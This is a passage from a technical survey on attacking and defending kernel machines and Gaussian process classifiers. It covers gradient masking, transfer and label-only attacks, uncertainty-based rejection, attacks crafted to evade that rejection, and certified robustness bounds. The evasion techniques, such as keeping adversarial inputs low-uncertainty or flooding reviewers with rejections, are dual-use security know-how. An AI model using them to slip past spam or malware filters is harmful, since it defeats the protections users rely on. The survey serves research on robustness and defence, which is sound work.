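They then average over several such vectors, 16 for most models and 32 for logistic regression. If this attack does more damage than the white-box one, the white-box gradient must be misleading.

The check found one clear case where projected gradient descent overstated robustness. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel by adding up many random waves, and for the Laplacian kernel some of those waves have extremely high frequencies. With 50,000 waves on KMNIST, this classifier kept 71% accuracy against projected gradient descent at 40/255 but only 8% against SPSA. This is probably because the exact gradient follows ripples too fine to matter, while SPSA smooths them out by comparing two nearby queries.

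For the ordinary kernel machines, SPSA was weaker than the white-box attack, often much weaker. On KMNIST at 40/255, the Gaussian support vector machine kept 59% accuracy against SPSA and 4% against the white-box attack. Yadav and colleagues take this as confirmation that these models have no gradient masking, but the check is not enough to show that.

SPSA's query distance $a$ is at most 0.001 per pixel, which on an image of 784 pixels is a Euclidean distance of 0.028. Over such a short distance, a kernel machine with a length scale of 0.5 or more is almost perfectly linear, so SPSA estimates the same gradient that the white-box attacker already has. If that gradient leads away from the boundary, as it does at $x=3$ in the two-point example, both attackers go the wrong way. The estimate is also noisy, because with 16 random vectors and 784 pixels its expected alignment with the true gradient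 is only about 0.14. This noise alone could explain why SPSA is weaker.

Both attacks also use the cross-entropy loss and search outward from the original image. When a model is extremely confident, this loss can become so flat that its changes round to zero, leaving neither attack with a direction to follow. SPSA can therefore rule out faulty or rippling gradients, but not a saturated loss or a smooth gradient that points the wrong way.

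This leaves the 73.4% figure in some doubt. The SPSA comparison for Gaussian logistic regression covers FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST. At the largest budget, SPSA reduced accuracy to 43% and 82%, while the white-box attack reduced it to 35% and 65%, so there is no sign of rippling gradients. An attack based on the ratio of class scores would be more informative. Yadav and colleagues cite the earlier finding that less smooth kernels resist gradient descent, but they didn't try the ratio attack that overcame this resistance on MNIST. They acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but they consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth loss surfaces. Smoothness doesn't rule out the problem, because the gradient in the two-point example is misleading even though the surface is perfectly smooth.

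### Would a transferred attack be a sharper test?

A smooth surrogate can provide an attack direction when the target's own gradient does not, as the straight line did in the two-point example. If a transferred attack beat a white-box attack with the same budget, that would show that the white-box attack had failed to find some evasions within its budget.

Han and Rubinstein came close to running this test. They trained five support vector machines with a length scale of 1 on separate sets of 10,000 digits and used the ratio attack to transfer examples between them. The target misclassified between 65% and 72% of the images at some point within 15 steps. The ordinary gradient attack, which used full knowledge of the target and twice as many steps, had succeeded on about 24%. The transfer attack did far better with less knowledge of the target, which is hard to explain without masking. The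 surrogates were as rough as the target, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a smooth surrogate would work.

The test is informative only when the transferred attack wins. A failure is ambiguous, like the one-step results of Grosse and colleagues.

A query-based attack that uses only labels, like the one Sun studies, would avoid this ambiguity because it needs no surrogate. The attacker starts from an image that the target already places in another class and works back towards the original, checking at each step whether the label is still wrong. The attack doesn't use the score's gradient, so a flat score doesn't hinder it. In the two-point example, an attacker who repeatedly halves the interval between $-1$ and $+1$ finds the boundary at both length scales. In high dimensions, the attack can still settle on a boundary point that isn't the nearest one. A sensible evaluation would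 therefore run it from several starting images, including examples transferred from a smooth surrogate, and keep the smallest change that works.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Separating regularisation from length scale resolves some of the conflict. Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation in RBF support vector machines at a length scale of about 7. In Han and Rubinstein's experiments, the ordinary gradient attack nearly always succeeded on digits at that length scale, so masking was probably not a serious problem there. Strong regularisation can therefore make a smooth classifier harder to fool by increasing how much the attacker must change the input, whereas shortening the length scale makes a gradient attack fail largely because the attacker can't find which changes would work.

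Yadav and colleagues also tested the benefit of small gradients more directly, by training Gaussian logistic regression with an added penalty on the size of the input gradient at each training point. When they compared the smallest successful change image by image, these models were the most robust of all those tested. This supports reducing steepness, but the penalty applies only at the training points. A Gaussian decision function with a short length scale is already almost flat there, with a slope of 0.003 in the two-point example, so it could satisfy the penalty without moving the boundary.

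Choosing models by clean accuracy can also mean passing over the most robust setting. On SVHN, Yadav and colleagues started from a Gaussian kernel machine with a length scale of 0.05 and let it learn which features matter. Its clean accuracy rose from 63% to 82%, but its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34% to 21%. For the Gaussian kernel, a fair comparison would require attacking every length scale with the ratio and label-only methods and reporting the smallest successful change alongside clean accuracy.

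## Can low confidence or a reject option catch adversarial examples?

A classifier with a reject option can decline to label an input and perhaps pass it to a person. Gaussian processes seem well suited to this because, with an RBF kernel, the latent mean returns to zero and the variance rises to its prior value far from the training data. If an attack moves an input that far from the data, both changes should be detectable.

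A defender can set a threshold on either one and reject an input $x$ when

$$|\bar m(x)| < t \quad\text{(by mean)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \bar v(x) > s \quad\text{(by variance)}.$$

A Gaussian process's predictive mean is small when the decision boundary is near or the training data are far away. Its variance is large when there are few training points nearby, even if the classifier is confident about the label. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses this variance to flag the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. It relies on a theorem that bounds the variance at a point using the number of training points within a given radius. The bound does not depend on the labels of those points, so an input altered to evade the classifier will also have a low variance if it lands among the wrong class's training data.

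### Where the altered input lands

The two-point example shows which attacks each rule can catch. The attacker starts with an input at $+1$ and moves it left. The table gives the noise-free regression mean and variance at three possible endpoints.

| Input ends at | Score, $\ell=0.5$ | Variance, $\ell=0.5$ | Score, $\ell=2$ | Variance, $\ell=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1, just past the boundary | −0.11 | 0.95 | −0.11 | 0.03 |
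| −1, on the other training point | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| −3, beyond the data | −0.0003 | 1.00 | −1.20 | 0.55 |

An attack that stops just past the boundary produces a weak score, so a threshold on the mean catches it at either length scale. If the attack goes all the way to $-1$, it is undetectable, because the altered input is identical to a genuine member of the other class. Most real attacks of this kind would stop short of a training point, but the closer they get to one, the harder they are for either rule to catch.

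The length scale matters when an attack overshoots. At $\ell=0.5$, both rules catch the input at $-3$. At $\ell=2$, the classifier is still confident there, so a threshold on the mean accepts the input, although the variance still gives some warning.

But the short length scale also causes false alarms. At $\ell=0.5$ the variance is already 0.96 halfway between the training points, so a variance threshold could hardly separate an ordinary input in the gap from one far outside the data.

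### Rejecting scores of zero

In their length-scale experiments, Grosse and colleagues also let the classifier reject any input with a latent mean of zero. This did not change how well classifiers with long length scales withstood transferred attacks. For short length scales, it helped or made no difference except in two cases, both on the highly imbalanced PDF malware data. There the default label was that of the larger class, so the classifier rejected inputs it would otherwise have labeled correctly.

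When Grosse and colleagues compared the two length scales again with rejection allowed, the long one lost its advantage in many cases. Some of the evidence for long length scales therefore depended on what the classifiers did when they had no information, which is another reason to be careful with it.

The rule also changes accuracy on unaltered inputs.

| Task | Short $\ell$, no rejection | Short $\ell$, rejection | Long $\ell$, no rejection | Long $\ell$, rejection |
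|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.4% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Android malware | 94.0% | 54.4% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Spam | 91.7% | 92.6% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, 9 or 1 | 98.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| SVHN, 9 or 1 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% |

(On the banknotes and the other pair of house numbers, rejection changed nothing.)

The Android result is by far the most striking, and the kernel explains it fairly well if the features are coded as 0 and 1. At $\ell=0.5$, an app that differs from a training app in $d$ features then has a similarity to it of $e^{-2d}$. Beyond about 18 differences, this is below $10^{-16}$ and is lost to rounding. At $\ell=1.9$, the similarity doesn't fall that low until about 266 differences.

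Grosse and colleagues don't say how they scored rejected clean inputs. If they counted rejections as errors, the Android filter rejected at least 40% of ordinary apps. If they left rejected apps out, it rejected at least 87%, because a filter that mislabels 45.6% of the apps it keeps but only 6% of all apps can keep at most 13%. The gains on spam are possible only if rejected inputs were left out, unless the team trained new classifiers for the comparison.

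Either way, the 94% looks much less impressive, because about 96% of the apps in the full Drebin collection are legitimate. A filter that labeled every app harmless would do as well on a test set with the same mix, and the short-length-scale classifier may have done little more than that.

The lack of any effect at long length scales is also less informative than it seems. Two images of digits with pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart, so at $\ell=8$ their similarity never falls below 0.002, and a rule that rejects only scores of exactly zero would almost never apply. A fairer test would set each classifier's threshold to reject, say, 5% of clean inputs, and then compare how many successful attacks each classifier catches.

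### Rejecting unusual means and variances

In their 2017 study *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse and colleagues used a rule closer to this. They rejected any input whose latent mean or variance fell outside the range covering 95% of the corresponding values on clean test data. The table shows the rejection rates alongside the classifier's accuracy on the same kinds of input when it cannot reject. The attacks were crafted on a neural network.

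| Task | Input | Accuracy without rejection | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | unaltered | 93% | 8% |
| Spam | one-step, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 7% | 6% |
| Spam | one-step, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 6% | 100% |
| Spam | optimised $L_2$ | 72% | 0% |
| 9 or 1 | unaltered | 99.6% | 9% |
| 9 or 1 | one-step, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 93% | 9% |
| 9 or 1 | one-step, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | 41% | 100% |
| 3 or 8 | unaltered | 94% | 0.4% |
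| 3 or 8 | one-step, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | 49% | 0% |
| PDF malware | unaltered | 99% | 11% |
| PDF malware | one-step, $\varepsilon=0.4$ | 95% | 0% |

On spam, rejection catches every adversarial example at $\varepsilon=0.2$, but the attack already works at $\varepsilon=0.1$, where the rule rejects fewer altered emails than ordinary ones, so an attacker would only need to take a smaller step. Rejection works better on the images of 9s and 1s, because the attack does little damage until the step is fairly large. At $\varepsilon=0.3$, accuracy falls to 54%, but the rule rejects 83% of the images.

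The zeros in the last column come partly from the rule itself. If the range covers signed scores, it runs from one class's negative scores to the other's positive scores, so it includes zero. The rule then rejects unusually strong scores and keeps weak ones, the opposite of rejecting low confidence. On PDF malware, the large one-step attack shrank the average score from about 0.3 to less than $10^{-10}$, and the rejection rate fell from 11% to zero. The variance should have risen, but if many clean files are already far from the training data, the highest possible variance may also lie within the normal range. The 3s and 8s probably have the same problem, since even unaltered images scored around $10^{-8}$.

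A simple threshold on confidence might have caught more of the optimised examples. On spam, the $L_2$ attack cut the average size of the score from 3.5 to 0.6, as one would expect if the altered emails lay close to the decision boundary. Grosse and colleagues considered these attacks especially hard to detect and suggested that the RBF kernel's use of Euclidean distance might be the reason. The choice of detection rule is a simpler explanation, although doubts about how the study produced its $L_2$ examples apply here too.

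### Examples that look certain

These attacks were not designed to avoid detection. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse and colleagues designed one that was. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier confident in the wrong label without making it more uncertain than it was about the original:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_{\text{wrong}}(x+\delta)>0.95,\qquad u(x+\delta)\le u(x).$$

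Here $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, and $u$ is its uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues call the results high-confidence, low-uncertainty examples. They trained each Gaussian process classifier on 750 inputs, using data on spam, two pairs of handwritten digits and two pairs of clothing items. They searched for $\delta$ with a standard gradient-based optimiser.

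The attack fooled the Gaussian process every time, though the classifier's confidence was often about 0.948, just below the required level. Staying below the uncertainty limit took very little extra change to the inputs compared with aiming only for high confidence. The average change per feature rose from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam and from 0.029 to 0.030 on the 3s and 8s, and stayed at 0.053 on the 9s and 1s. The classifier for trousers and ankle boots was the hardest to attack, with an average change of 0.194.

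The uncertainty limit may even help the search for adversarial examples. Lowering the variance moves the altered points towards training points, which counteracts the tendency of gradient attacks to move into regions without data. In the two-moons demonstration in *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, adding the limit forces the altered points closer to the training data.

Grosse and colleagues don't give the length scales of these classifiers, which makes it harder to generalise from the perfect success rate. With a logistic link, a probability of 0.95 requires a latent mean of at least 2.9. The scores of the 2017 study's classifier for 3s and 8s were far below that, so the later classifier must have been much smoother or had much larger scores. When the length scale is very short, confidence is high only close to training points, if at all. The attacker might then have to change an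 image so much that it actually resembled the other class. Nobody seems to have measured how the size of the change this attack needs depends on the length scale.

### Do they fool other models?

The Gaussian process served partly as a surrogate for Bayesian neural networks, the study's main interest. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights, and their uncertainty is measured by how much their answers vary across repeated draws from it. This uncertainty is too uneven for an attacker to optimise easily, so the Gaussian process provides a smooth substitute.

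The examples significantly reduced the accuracy of a Bayesian network, an ordinary neural network and a second Gaussian process trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ examples, transferred for comparison, left average accuracy between 50% and over 90%, higher than with the new attack.

The effect on the Bayesian network's uncertainty is more worrying for a defender. On clean inputs and the $L_2$ examples, the network was generally more confident when it was right. On the new examples this was reversed. The network was confident about many of its mistakes and unsure about some inputs it still labelled correctly, so a confidence threshold would tend to reject correct answers and let wrong ones through.

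The comparison is somewhat unfair to the $L_2$ attack, though. Grosse and colleagues set its confidence parameter $\kappa$ to 0.7, which in a two-class network requires a probability of about 0.67 for the wrong class. Their own attack required 0.95. A larger $\kappa$ might have produced confident mistakes as well.

They conclude that these measures cannot serve as a defence. This is reasonable if it means that a threshold on uncertainty won't stop an attacker who plans for it. But rejection may still help against attackers who don't plan for it, as the spam results at $\varepsilon=0.2$ suggest.

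### Newer tests

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*. They trained a ResNet50 neural network to tell photographs from AI-generated images, and used the variance of a Gaussian process trained on learned features to decide when to reject the network's answers. Without rejection, projected gradient descent at the largest attack budget caused the network to label all 8,000 AI-generated images as natural.

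| Attack | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 51% | 95% |
| One-step, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 65% | 91% |
| Projected gradient descent, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 99.7% | 70% |
| Projected gradient descent, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 100% | 78% |

On average across both attacks and three budgets, rejecting answers based on the variance removed 80% of the wrong ones and kept 84% of the correct ones. Without an attack, this rejected only about 4% of correctly labelled photographs and 2% of correctly labelled AI images.

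Projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, was easier to catch than the one-step attack, so a longer search doesn't by itself make an example harder to detect. Unlike the $L_2$ attack, projected gradient descent doesn't stop at the smallest change that works, so it may push an image's features well away from those of either class.

However, Yumlembam and colleagues crafted the attacks to fool ResNet50, without trying to keep the variance low enough to avoid rejection. Even with no attacker, on images from five generators it hadn't seen in training, the detector rejected only 13% to 42% of the AI images that ResNet50 had mistaken for photographs. The rest presumably had features close enough to those of real photographs to keep the variance low.

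In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked uncertainty directly. Their main classification test used a Bayesian neural network trained on handwritten digits, which was normally more uncertain about images of letters. Changes to the images with a Euclidean size of 0.5 almost erased this difference. The attack sharply reduced accuracy on the network's most certain answers at every threshold, because the letters no longer stood out as uncertain.

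It was easier to lower the network's confidence on digits than to raise its confidence on letters. The same is probably true of a Gaussian process, because an attacker can raise the variance by moving an input away from the data in almost any direction, but can lower it only by moving towards training points. A reject option therefore gives attackers a new goal, which is to cause rejections. Someone who can't get spam past a filter might still alter enough messages to overwhelm whoever reviews the rejected ones.

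These attacks can also work without full knowledge of the target. When Arce and colleagues tested them on wine-quality predictions, an attacker who had the training data but assumed the wrong network architecture did almost as well as a white-box attacker. That was a regression task, and the target was again a Bayesian network.

No equivalent experiment exists yet for kernel classifiers. Yadav and colleagues required every model in their main comparison to give a label, so their results don't show whether rejection would help. The most useful test would transfer high-confidence, low-uncertainty adversarial examples to Gaussian processes with a range of length scales, and set every rejection threshold to reject the same share of clean inputs.

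## What can be guaranteed against every attack, transferred or not?

A failed attack proves little, because a better one might succeed. A certified bound proves that no permitted change to an input can shift the classifier's output by more than a stated amount. The bound holds however the attacker finds the change, so it covers any transferred attack that makes a permitted change, and misleading gradients can't make it look better than it is.

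A guarantee against every attack is pessimistic about transferred attacks because it must cover the worst permitted change. For a linear classifier that change is easy to find, so the white-box results of Demontis and colleagues show what a perfect bound would give. On their weakly regularised linear support vector machine, such a bound would certify at most 4% of the images for a budget of 1, although 72% survive attacks transferred from a smooth linear surrogate. For Gaussian processes the worst change is harder to find, and a bound may also overestimate its effect.

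### Changing a few features of any input

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification*, consider an attacker who can change only a few features but can set each to any value in its range. The attacker starts with an input that the classifier labels confidently and tries to make it confident in a wrong label. In their example, a self-driving car should stop if it is only 55% sure that a light is green, so the dangerous change is from 99% sure that the light is red to 99% sure that it is green.

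They call a prediction "confident" if its latent mean is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the latent means at the training points. A fixed probability would be a poor threshold, because a defender could regularise the classifier until it never reached 95% confidence and then claim perfect security.

The RBF kernel is a product of one factor per feature. If the attacker moves feature $d$ from $u$ to $v$ and leaves the rest alone, the score changes by

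$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\big[k(v,x_{i,d})-k(u,x_{i,d})\big]\,k(x_{-d},x_{i,-d}),$$

where $x_{-d}$ is the input without feature $d$. Smith and colleagues need the largest value this can take for any $u$, $v$ and $x_{-d}$. They simplify the problem by letting each training point have its own best $u$ and $v$, although a real input has only one of each. The brackets become fixed numbers, which leaves a sum of bumps over the other features.

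To bound the peak of that sum, they evaluate it on a grid. With positive weights, a grid spacing of $s$ and $p$ dimensions, the true peak is at most $e^{ps^2/8\ell^2}$ times the highest grid value. With $s=0.25$ and $p=2$, this factor is 1.06 at $\ell=0.5$ but 4.8 at $\ell=0.1$, so a short length scale needs a much finer grid. When there are many features, they first project the training points onto a few principal components. Projection never moves two points further apart, so it can only raise a sum of positive bumps, and the bound stays valid. (They replace negative bumps by pairing them with positive ones.)

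The method calculates a limit on how far each feature can move the score. It then adds up these limits, largest first, until the total reaches the gap between the two confidence thresholds. The number of limits added is the fewest features the attacker could need to change.

Using a different $u$ and $v$ for each training point can make the limits very loose. Four separate bumps in a row, each of height 1, would give a limit of 4, although no single move can gain much more than 1. Smith and colleagues therefore cut the feature's range into slices and bound each path through them separately. On a credit-approval dataset with 14 features, the thresholds were 2.13 apart. With one slice, the limit for the most influential feature was 2.48, so the bound couldn't rule out an attack that changes only one feature. With 100 slices, the limit fell to 1.88, which proves that an attacker must change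 at least two features, but the calculation took 335 seconds instead of 49.

In a three-feature example from their 2019 preprint, Smith and colleagues calculated that changing two features could have an effect of at most 3.94, too little to close the gap of 3.97, so an attack must change all three. The largest effect they found in a million two-feature changes was 3.49, so the limit was fairly tight.

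### What the length scale and sparse approximations do

The table gives their results for a classifier that tells handwritten 0s from 1s using 475 pixels.

| Length scale | Accuracy | Gap between thresholds | Pixels the attacker must change, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 90.5% | 12.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.9 | 76 |
| 21.5 | 100% | 3.5 | 44 |
| 46.4 | 99.0% | 2.5 | 58 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel alters the similarity to a training image by at most 10% at a length scale of $\ell=2.15$ and 0.5% at $\ell=10$. The gap also shrinks as the length scale grows, but more slowly at first. Dividing the gap by the number of pixels gives a rough limit of 0.84 per pixel at $\ell=2.15$ and 0.06 at $\ell=10$. Increasing the length scale beyond 10 brings no steady gain.

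Short length scales don't always do worse. On the banknote data, the shortest one gave a more accurate and more robust classifier than intermediate ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that a large change to a feature moves the input away from the training data, where the score fades to zero and can't reach the opposite threshold. The classifier may still mislabel such an input, but not confidently, so the guarantee is most useful for a classifier that rejects inputs with weak scores.

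The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary misclassification. In an eight-feature synthetic example, the thresholds were 0.32 apart and one feature could move the score by at most 0.22, so at least two features must change to cross from one threshold to the other. But if the thresholds are about equally far from zero, each is only 0.16 away, and the same limit doesn't rule out flipping the label of a barely confident input by changing a single feature. A malware author who only needs the score to fall below zero would have an easier task than the one this guarantee covers.

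The results for 0s and 1s also depend on a sparse approximation, which replaces the 1,000 training images with four artificial ones called inducing points. Using fewer inducing points makes the bound tighter and often makes the function smoother. On the credit data, going from two inducing points to ten raised accuracy from 79% to 82%, but the limit for one feature rose from 1.6 to 70.8. A search through five million pairs of inputs confirmed that, with six or more inducing points, changing one feature could be enough for an attack to succeed, so the higher limit was not just the result of a loose calculation. More inducing points don't always weaken the guarantee, though. On a harder task (digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9), the bound reached two pixels only with 128 inducing points. In every case the guarantee applies to the simplified classifier, so the defender has to use that one.

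The Gaussian process had a better guarantee than logistic regression on credit (three features versus one) and, at some length scales, on banknotes (two versus one). On spam, neither had a guarantee against an attack on a single feature.

Smith and colleagues also attacked another classifier for 0s and 1s, with $\ell=4$. The usual saliency attack often failed because pushing pixels to their extremes sent the score back towards zero. They instead searched each chosen pixel's range for the most damaging value, and found an attack that changed five pixels. The bound guaranteed that a successful attack needs at least three, so the true minimum is between three and five. That is far below most of the figures in the table, so other settings, such as the kernel variance, must matter a great deal.

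The guarantee was weaker for the exponential kernel, which is the Laplacian kernel that Yadav and colleagues found more robust in many of their image tests. The two results don't contradict each other, because Yadav and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel slightly, and the guarantee is weaker partly because it relies on approximating the exponential kernel with seven RBF kernels.

### Changing every feature a little

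Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, let every feature of a given input change by up to $\gamma$, which defines a box $T$ of permitted inputs. They look for the lowest and highest probability that the classifier gives to a class anywhere in $T$. In a two-class problem, if the probability of the original label stays above one half throughout $T$, the box contains no adversarial examples.

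Their method, branch and bound, splits the box. The two-point example shows how, using only the latent mean because its sign decides the label. With $\ell=2$, a starting point of $x=1.5$ and an allowed change of 1.2, the box runs from 0.3 to 2.7. The score is $2.54\,[k(x,1)-k(x,-1)]$. Over the whole box, $k(x,1)$ is never below 0.697 and $k(x,-1)$ is never above 0.810, so the score is at least $2.54\times(0.697-0.810)=-0.29$. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't rule out a wrong label.

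The two extremes occur at opposite ends of the box, however, so splitting it at 1.5 helps.

| Part of the box | Lowest $k(x,1)$ | Highest $k(x,-1)$ | Score is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.697 | 0.810 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.941 | 0.810 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 to 2.7 | 0.697 | 0.458 | 0.61 |

Both halves are now safe, so no change of up to 1.2 can flip the label. The same split works at $\ell=0.5$, where the gradient at 1.5 would lead an attacker away from the boundary.

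To bound the probability and not just the label, Blaas and colleagues need the variance as well. They divide the possible latent scores into intervals from $a_j$ to $b_j$ and use

$$\pi_{\min}(T)\;\ge\;\sum_j \lambda(a_j)\,\min_{x\in T}\int_{a_j}^{b_j}\mathcal N\big(f\mid \bar m(x),\bar v(x)\big)\,df,$$

where $\lambda$ is the link function. In words, they treat every score in an interval as if it were the lowest one there, and assume the least favourable mean and variance in the box for each interval. Evaluating the classifier at any point in the box gives a limit from the other side. The algorithm keeps splitting the least settled box until the two limits are within a chosen tolerance. It always finishes, and the limits are valid even if the user stops it early.

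The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of features that may change. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) extended the method to more kernels, regression and sparse approximations, and gave exact formulas for the logistic link, but they did not remove this exponential growth. They cut the spam data from 57 features to 11. For images of 14 by 14 pixels, they let only small patches change, such as ten pixels in one example, so these guarantees do not cover an attacker who can alter all 196 pixels.

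Within those limits, the method shows how much a gradient attack can miss. Blaas and colleagues compared their bounds with the one-step attack that Grosse and colleagues had designed for Gaussian processes. On two images of digits, the attack found no adversarial example even when the chosen pixels could take any value, although the bounds proved that some existed. On a two-feature dataset, the gradient pointed away from the boundary, so no step size would have worked. Patanè and colleagues added a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack to the comparison, and it also sometimes underestimated the worst case.

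The choice of approximation matters too. Blaas and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability in a box around each of 50 test inputs. On the two-feature data and the digits, classifiers trained with expectation propagation were about five times as robust by this measure as those trained with the Laplace approximation, which Grosse and colleagues used. On spam the difference was small. However, the measure doesn't count changed labels, and a classifier that always answered 50% would get a perfect score. The experiments also don't show which length scale is safer, because the length scales were fitted during training along with the other settings.

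### A bound from the closest pair of training points

*Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples* (Maeshima and Otsuka, 2024) gives a formula that takes much less computation. It uses a training point $x_1$, the most similar training point $x_2$ with the opposite label, the size of the change and the kernel. The paper's classifier is unusual because it draws a random score from the Gaussian process's prediction and returns the score's sign. The "probability of a successful attack" is therefore the probability that this score has the wrong sign, not the share of attacks that succeed.

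For an altered copy $x$ of a positive training point, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong label})<\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mu=\frac{k(x_1,x)-k(x_2,x)}{k(x_1,x_1)-k(x_1,x_2)}-\epsilon.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the only training data. The formula places $x$ on the line from $x_1$ towards $x_2$, at the distance the attacker can reach.

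The bound assumes that, at every point at that distance, the full model's mean is within $\epsilon$ of the two-point mean and is positive. The second assumption already includes most of what a defender would want to prove, because an ordinary Gaussian process classifier gives the right label whenever the mean is positive. The bound therefore covers only the errors that the random draw adds.

The two-point example meets both assumptions with $\epsilon=0$. For a change of 0.5 starting from $+1$, the formula gives 0.23 at $\ell=0.5$ and 0.00001 at $\ell=2$. Both values are correct, but the two classifiers would assign the same labels without the random draw. The values differ mostly because the variance rises faster when the length scale is short.

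The formula can fail in two dimensions. In one example, two training points with opposite labels are 0.5 apart, $\ell=1$, the kernel variance is 100, and the attacker can move 0.1 from one of the points. Moving towards the other point gives an error probability of 0.015, which is the claimed maximum, but moving sideways gives 0.159. The sideways step keeps the mean higher (0.995 against 0.612), but the variance is about 13 times as large because the step leaves the line between the training points.

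The proof in the paper's first version misses this because one step requires the altered input to be less similar to $x_1$ than $x_2$ is. Small changes, which matter most for adversarial examples, don't meet that condition.

Maeshima and Otsuka tested the formula on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that it held for at least 98.9% of the images in every setting. But they moved each image straight towards its nearest neighbour in the other class, so the test could not have revealed the sideways problem. The reported values also don't match the kernel they print. With the shorter length scale (about 2.2) and a change of 10, that kernel would make every bound almost exactly 0.5 or higher, but their averages for the largest bound run from 0.21 to 0.39, so the experiment must have used a different kernel or different units.

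### Comparing the guarantees

| | Few-feature bound | Box bound | Closest-pair bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Confident labels becoming confidently wrong | The class probability, and so the label | Errors from a random draw, under strong assumptions |
| Which inputs | Any input in the permitted range | One chosen input at a time | Altered training points |
| Main cost | Grows with the square of the number of slices | Can grow exponentially with the number of features that change | A search for the nearest training point of the other class |
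| Largest example | 475 pixels, with four inducing points | 11 spam features, or small image patches | 150,528 pixel values |

The box bound is the only one of the three that can measure almost exactly how robust a label is, but it can't handle whole images. It could still test Grosse and colleagues' length-scale results on their banknote data, which have only four features. Their two classifiers were equally accurate on these data, and running branch and bound on each would show which has the more distant boundary, without relying on a surrogate or gradient.

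## Must a classifier lose accuracy to gain robustness?

No attacker can fool a classifier that gives every input the same label, but such a classifier is useless. Grosse and colleagues mention it as an extreme case in their formal argument that a fixed guarantee against evasion conflicts with learning. Their argument proves a weaker claim, but other researchers have since worked out when robustness reduces accuracy and roughly by how much.

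### A secure radius around each training point

Grosse and colleagues start with a classifier that draws a ball of fixed radius around every training point. An input inside a ball gets the label of the point at its centre, and the classifier rejects everything else. They assume that nothing inside a ball truly belongs to another class. An attacker who wants a different label must therefore move the input into another class's ball, but the input then truly belongs to that class, so it is not an evasion.

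A Gaussian process regression model matches this classifier if it rejects inputs with weak scores and no input has a nonzero similarity to more than one training point. The matrix of similarities between training points is then the identity matrix, and the predicted mean is $k(x,x_n)\,y_n$, where $x_n$ is the only training point with nonzero similarity to $x$. The rejection threshold is the similarity at the edge of a ball.

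According to the theorem, if the matrix is not the identity, training points influence predictions jointly, and the model may label inputs outside every ball. The proof considers the highest score possible outside the balls. If that score is above the threshold, the model labels an input outside every ball and is not secure. Otherwise, it is still secure. The same reasoning applies to the lowest score and the other class.

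In the two-point example with $\ell=2$, the model labels some inputs outside the balls. A radius of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.88. The input at $x=3$ is two units from the nearest training point and has a similarity of only 0.61 to it, but the model labels it because its score of 1.20 is above the threshold.

However, a model can learn and stay secure. With a Laplacian kernel in the same example, the size of the score never exceeds the similarity to the nearest training point, so the model labels nothing outside the balls. At $\ell=2$ the two training points have a similarity of 0.37, so the matrix is far from the identity. Grosse and colleagues allow for this in the conference version, where they claim only that the model "potentially" labels inputs outside the balls. They make a stronger claim in the preprint.

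An identity matrix doesn't guarantee security either. Suppose a kernel on a line falls linearly from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1, and two training points with the same label are 1.2 apart. Their similarity is 0, so the matrix is the identity. The midpoint has a similarity of 0.4 to each point, so its score is 0.8. If the balls have a radius of 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, and the model labels the midpoint even though it is outside both balls.

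That label is probably correct, since the midpoint lies between two examples of the same class. Labelling inputs outside the balls makes errors possible, but the argument's main weakness is that the theorem assumes nothing about the true labels there, so it can't show that any errors occur.

The secure classifier does learn to some extent. As the preprint points out, it is a nearest-neighbour classifier with a cut-off, and with unlimited data its balls might cover everything the classifier will ever see. The drawback is how much data it needs. Going by volume alone, covering a ten-dimensional unit cube with balls of radius 0.25 would take at least 411,000 training points. Real data fill much less of the cube, so the true number may be far lower.

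The equivalence also needs a kernel that reaches zero, and the RBF kernel used in the experiments never does. It comes close when the length scale is very short, since two points ten length scales apart have a similarity of about $2\times10^{-22}$. The short-length-scale Android classifier, which lost a lot of accuracy once it could reject inputs, was probably near this extreme.

### Two sources of error under attack

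*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) shows how much error is unavoidable when an attacker can move any input by up to $r$ and the two classes may overlap. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class 1. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more likely class, has the lowest possible error.

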